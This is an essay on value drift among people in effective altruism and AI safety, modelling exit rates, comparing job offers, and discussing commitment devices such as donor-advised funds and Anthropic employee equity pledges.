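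Todd guessed that 10% of the most engaged people in EA would drop out in the first five years, 7% of the rest in the next five, and 15% of the remainder over the following twenty. With these guesses, the share remaining after 30 years is 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85, or about 71%. For someone with 40 working years ahead, this comes to roughly 30 years of involvement. Todd concluded that much of these people's impact would come from work they do at least 15 years in the future.

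That conclusion changes for people outside the core, who have more reason to contribute early. If each rate is three times as high, the first becomes 30%, which matches Todd's estimate for enthusiasts who may lack social ties to the movement. About 30% of people then remain after 30 years, and the expected length of involvement falls to 19 years, about half of which come in the first 15.

### Comparing two offers

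Suppose an engineer can take a software job in a city where several of her friends work on AI safety, or a better-paid one in a city where she knows nobody. We use invented yearly exit rates of 5% for the first job and 12% for the second. If we count her as contributing in every year that she starts committed, her expected number of contributing years in ten is (1 − (1 − r)^10) / r, where r is the exit rate. That gives about 8.0 years in the first job and 6.0 in the second.

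The second job would therefore have to let her contribute about a third more each year to match the first. If she would give $15,000 a year to safety research in the first job, she would need to give about $20,000 in the second.

The answer varies a lot with the rates. The table shows how much more she would have to contribute each year in the second job.

| Exit rate in the first job | Second job at 8% | Second job at 12% | Second job at 20% |
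|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% more | 52% more | 105% more |
| 5% | 14% more | 33% more | 80% more |
| 10% | 8% less | 8% more | 46% more |

This range is realistic. West's count of staff at EA organisations was compatible with any rate between 2% and 10% a year, and nobody has measured the rate for any kind of ordinary job.

Even a well-measured rate could mislead her, because it may not show how much the job would change her own chance of staying committed. People who accept a well-paid job far from their friends may already have been less committed. If that explains half of the gap between 5% and 12%, her own rate in the second job would be 8.5%, and she would need to contribute only 16% more each year.

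Her plans also affect the comparison. If she thinks the next three years matter most for AI safety, the second job needs to allow only about 7% more than the first, because few people drift in so short a time. If she plans to build skills for eight years and then look for a safety job, she would still have to find one, and the chance that she will still want one by then is 66% in the first job and 36% in the second.

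The comparison needs a further adjustment if the work at an AI lab itself does harm. Suppose the second offer is for capabilities work, and each year of it does a fifth as much harm as a committed year at the first job would do good. Over ten years, including those after she has stopped caring, the harm cancels two committed years' worth of good. She would then have to contribute two thirds more in each committed year, instead of one third more. People in AI safety disagree about how harmful such work is, and some think that a careful lab does good by staying ahead, so she would have to choose her own figure for the harm.

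### Before accepting

Someone taking a non-safety job should write down her reasons before her first day, while she has no colleagues to disappoint and no shares to lose. A page is enough. For example, she could write that she wants to learn to run large training jobs, expects to learn this within two years, and will then apply to safety teams.

It should also name a few events that would make her leave, and a friend should be able to check whether they have happened. Someone who likes her colleagues may never conclude that the company has stopped taking safety seriously, but she can fairly easily see whether it has released a model that failed one of the company's own published tests.

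No one seems to have tested whether such notes help people in AI safety. The case for them comes mostly from accounts like Shaya Zarkesh's, who recognised the extent of his motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic. A note can fail because its writer doesn't yet know the company and may pick the wrong events. She should be free to revise it as long as she keeps the old version and writes down what she has learned since.

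A review date gives her a reason to reread it. She could ask a friend outside the company to keep a copy and invite her to a review meeting a year later, so that the meeting doesn't depend on her remembering. The friend should not own shares in the company or be hoping for a donation from her. If the meeting falls two weeks before many of her shares vest, she will almost certainly decide to wait, so a date soon after vesting is better.

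If she works at a lab, confidentiality may prevent her from telling her friend about an unreleased model or an internal argument, but she can say what she has done for AI safety in the past year and whether she still intends to leave. The review will achieve little if her friend is too polite to ask why one of her answers has changed.

She also needs to know what leaving would cost. Suppose a lab pays her a salary of $250,000, $200,000 of her shares will vest over the coming year, and a safety organisation would pay her $130,000. Moving would cost her $320,000 before tax in the first year. She should add any fee for exercising options and any matched donation she would forfeit, and check whether her visa or health insurance depends on the job.

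It helps to do this calculation before accepting because she can still ask for more cash and less equity, or for more time to exercise her options after leaving. She can also choose a flat she could afford on $130,000. But someone who updates the calculation every month as the share price rises may find it harder to leave than someone who never looks.

### Once the job has started

Joey Savoie suggested donating monthly, or asking an employer to send a fixed part of each salary to charity before it reaches the employee's bank account. With either arrangement, giving continues until the employee stops it. Savoie based this suggestion on common sense rather than a trial. Salary deductions avoid the expired cards that end many monthly donations, but they normally stop when the employee changes jobs. Automatic giving can also continue after someone has lost interest. That helps the charity, but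 a programme can't treat a donation as proof that one of its alumni would still apply for a safety role.

Savoie recommended a donor-advised fund for people who want to give but haven't decided where. A donor pays money into this charitable account, usually gets the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from it later. She can't take the money back. If she instead keeps the money in a savings account for five years, and has a 10% chance each year of losing her desire to give, there is a 41% chance that she will have lost it by the end.

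A donor-advised fund, however, commits the money to charity in general, not to AI safety. Daniel, the fictional lab employee who lost interest, could recommend a grant to his old school. Priya could recommend one for pandemic preparedness, which is an advantage if she was right to change causes. Donors can also leave the money in the fund for years, and they can't use it for political campaigns.

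A trial pledge suits someone who doesn't yet know how much she can afford to give. It is unclear whether trials themselves make people more likely to keep giving. Since a trial ends automatically, she should set a date at the start for deciding whether to renew it.

Studies of activists and churchgoers give some evidence that regular contact with people in the field helps sustain commitment, although people largely choose their own company, so the contact may partly reflect commitment they already had. A monthly call with one person is probably easier to keep up than a general intention to attend events, because missing it lets somebody down. Two or three such contacts would be safer, in case one of them moves away or leaves the field. Contact can also discourage people whom safety organisations have repeatedly turned down. Contact with others who contribute in their spare time may help them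 more than contact with friends who talk mostly about their jobs at safety institutes.

A small project gives her something to talk about on those calls. She might spend eight weeks repeating a published experiment for a workshop, or write a response to a government consultation on AI. Someone else should set the deadline, since she could easily move her own. Doing the project with an organisation she might want to join would be better still. Savoie thought that volunteering for a charity and doing good work there was often a better route to a job than a degree, because staff who have worked with someone for months don't need to judge them from a CV.

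The evidence that side projects sustain commitment is indirect. Among the Wisconsin law students, those who had protested were more likely to take public-interest jobs, and protest predicted this better than stated interest did, but the protesters may have cared more to begin with. Projects most often fail because they are too big. An employment contract can give the employer rights over work done at home, and staff at a lab may need its approval to publish anything about AI, so anyone planning a project should check for both restrictions before starting.

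Finally, savings can make it possible to resign without another job. Someone who spends $5,000 a month and saves $2,500 will have saved a year's expenses after two years. Joe Carlsmith planned something similar when he joined Anthropic. This approach works only if spending stays low as pay rises. Saving can also become an excuse for not giving, as it did for Savoie's fictional Alice. A fixed target and date would help prevent that.

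Donating leaves less money to save, and money in a donor-advised fund can't be used for rent after quitting a job. Someone who hopes to move into safety work should probably build her savings first and give a small amount automatically in the meantime. A large reserve is less necessary for someone who expects to contribute only money.

### Promises to donate lab equity

Many lab employees hold most of their wealth in shares they can't yet sell, so they can promise to donate long before they can give. Anthropic encourages such promises by matching the gifts up to a limit, at 3:1 for early employees and 1:1 for newer ones. The less generous terms seem to apply only to people who joined from 2025 onwards.

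The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (October 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its pledge-matching program. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could be worth about $53 billion.

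On these figures, the match is 2.3 times what employees pledged. If Anthropic matches every pledge at either 3:1 or 1:1, about two thirds of the pledged value must come from people on the older 3:1 terms. Most of the staff joined recently, so a minority of early employees probably pledged most of the money.

The promises differ in how firmly they bind people. The Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity. They also expected to donate most of the rest, but were not obliged to. According to UA.News, the total donated will depend on whether employees keep their commitments, which suggests that at least some could break them. Once an employee has transferred shares to a charity or a donor-advised fund, they cannot take them back.

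The best-known promise is the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven had made it, and cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, put 80% of their equity at $112 billion by the time the company listed in November. Breaking such a public promise would embarrass the founders, but a charity probably couldn't make them keep it unless they have also signed binding agreements. Keeping it would also now mean giving up more than five times as much as the January estimate implied.

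Nobody knows yet how many employees will follow through. Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people made rich by AI to feel more urgency. Adam Nash also thought this generation would give faster, but he runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in their giving.

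Pledging also gives employees some influence over the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as giving staff special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that these shares carry votes on limited matters and no right to profits. The arrangement might appeal to someone who took a product job hoping to influence the company. Like the match and any encouragement from recruiters, it is a reason not to treat a pledge as a pure sign of altruism.

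A pledge doesn't show commitment to AI safety either, since employees choose which causes to support. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and organisations associated with EA, but EA also includes global health and animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, is one of the charities already in touch with Anthropic staff.

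Suppose a recent Anthropic recruit has $1 million in equity and wants to give away a quarter of it in four years. If she makes a binding pledge and Anthropic matches it, charities will receive $500,000 at today's share price. If she doesn't pledge, receives no match, and has a 12% chance of losing interest each year, charities can expect about $150,000. She would prefer not to pledge only if she thought an unrestricted dollar was more than three times as useful as a dollar committed to charity.

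The employee who had pledged half of their equity later wondered whether the pledge was a mistake, because the good done by political donations might outweigh the match and tax relief. AI policy has become a much larger political issue since Carlsmith's post, so others may have the same regret. A person could allow for this by pledging less than the maximum.

Before signing, an employee should find out:

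- who could enforce the pledge, and by what date she must transfer the shares
- whether it covers shares that haven't vested
- what happens to the match if she resigns or the company dismisses her
- which organisations can receive the money
- whether she can change the recipient later

OpenAI's staff have had less certainty. In November 2025 the company let current and former employees donate vested equity after a delay of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). It had held earlier rounds in 2021 and 2022. Staff then had only a short time to choose an amount and take tax advice. If 10% of would-be donors lose interest each year, about 15% will do so during an 18-month delay. An employee of a private company can promise to donate her shares, but she may be unable to do so until the company allows it.

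### Whether to bind oneself

Savoie extended his argument from money to careers. He thought that if drift is common, people should prefer training and experience that are hard to use outside altruistic work. They might study development economics instead of general economics, or work for a prestigious charity instead of a prestigious firm. He compared this to keeping only healthy food in the house. Keeping options open is valuable for someone who will still want to do altruistic work later, but it also makes that work easier to abandon.

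The AI safety equivalent might be a doctorate in a narrow alignment topic instead of one in machine learning. Someone with a machine learning doctorate could join a safety team or build advertising software. An alignment specialist would find it a little harder to move into advertising, but AI skills are so widely useful that even a narrow degree probably wouldn't keep her in safety work for long.

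A commitment may bind a person to a mistake. People usually know more at 32 than at 25, and AI safety is changing quickly, so a research topic that seems important now may not matter in five years. A reader who replied to Savoie preferred to ask how to build surroundings where people can act on their values, rather than how to lock them in.

Binding commitments can also exhaust people. Someone who has promised 20 hours a week on top of a full-time job may keep going until she can't bear to think about AI, when she could have sustained five hours a week for a decade. Savoie thought his figures counted slightly against this worry, because the more dedicated people he knew had drifted less. But they had chosen their own level of dedication, so his figures can't show what would happen to someone who pushed herself to match them.

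A strict commitment may also make someone miss a better opening. An engineer who has promised to stay at a payments firm for three years and donate a fifth of her salary might turn down a job at a new safety institute during her first year at the firm.

To weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, suppose, using the earlier rates, that 5% of people leave a narrow path each year and 12% leave a flexible one. Both paths allow the same yearly contribution, but there is some chance that the narrow path becomes useless after three years, while people on the flexible path can adapt without loss. Over ten years, the narrow path still has the larger expected contribution unless that chance is above about 39%. If only 8% leave the flexible path each year, the threshold falls to about 18%. Savoie's advice therefore depends on drift being common and on narrow paths reducing it, and there is little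 evidence about whether they do.

For most people, it seems better to make binding commitments about money than about a career. A donor who chooses the wrong charity loses some money, but someone who spends six years on the wrong specialism can't get those years back. Promises that expire are also safer than permanent ones. A person could commit to giving 5% for two years, or promise not to stop contributing without first waiting a month and talking to two friends. Either promise would catch drift through neglect and still let her stop if she had a good reason.

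### What programmes and funders can do

Programmes can make several of these steps easier. They could offer alumni who take ordinary jobs a partner for the yearly review, perhaps someone from an earlier cohort. They could send openings to everyone who wants them, including new parents and people who have been silent for years. Small grants for computing costs or a conference ticket would help people finish projects in their spare time.

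A funder can also cover living expenses between jobs. It could not replace the $320,000 that the engineer in the earlier example would lose by leaving a lab, and probably shouldn't try. But someone at a payments firm with no shares at stake may need only six months of expenses, or $30,000 at $5,000 a month, to look for a safety role full time. She may find nothing and return to industry more discouraged than before, so the funder should first ask for some sign that safety organisations would consider her.

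Alumni at labs may need advice more than money. They have to understand equity pledges, share sales and exit agreements, and many charities will be trying to reach them before spring 2027. The head of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that relationships with donors' advisers might matter more than contact with the donors themselves. Alumni would therefore benefit from an adviser who isn't raising money for anyone. A programme that hopes for donations from its alumni can't easily be that adviser, but it could pay an independent lawyer or tax specialist to advise them.

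People whom safety organisations keep rejecting may give up on the field. They may be too experienced to enjoy running a beginners' reading group but not specialised enough to get hired. A programme that rejects someone could tell her whether she came close and suggest a specific task she could do while keeping her present job. It should also show that people outside safety jobs count, for example by reporting what alumni in other jobs have given, published or built.

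Whether this support is worth the cost depends on what alumni do when they stay committed. Suppose, for illustration, that regular calls and events cost $300 a year for each alumnus and cut the yearly exit rate from 12% to 8%. Over ten years, each alumnus would stay committed for about one extra year, at a cost of roughly $2,800 per extra year. If they only gave 1% of a $150,000 salary, that year would raise $1,500. If they gave 10%, it would raise $15,000. Alumni who do useful research or later move into safety work could be worth much more, so a programme should ask people what they contribute and hope to contribute before deciding how much to spend on support.
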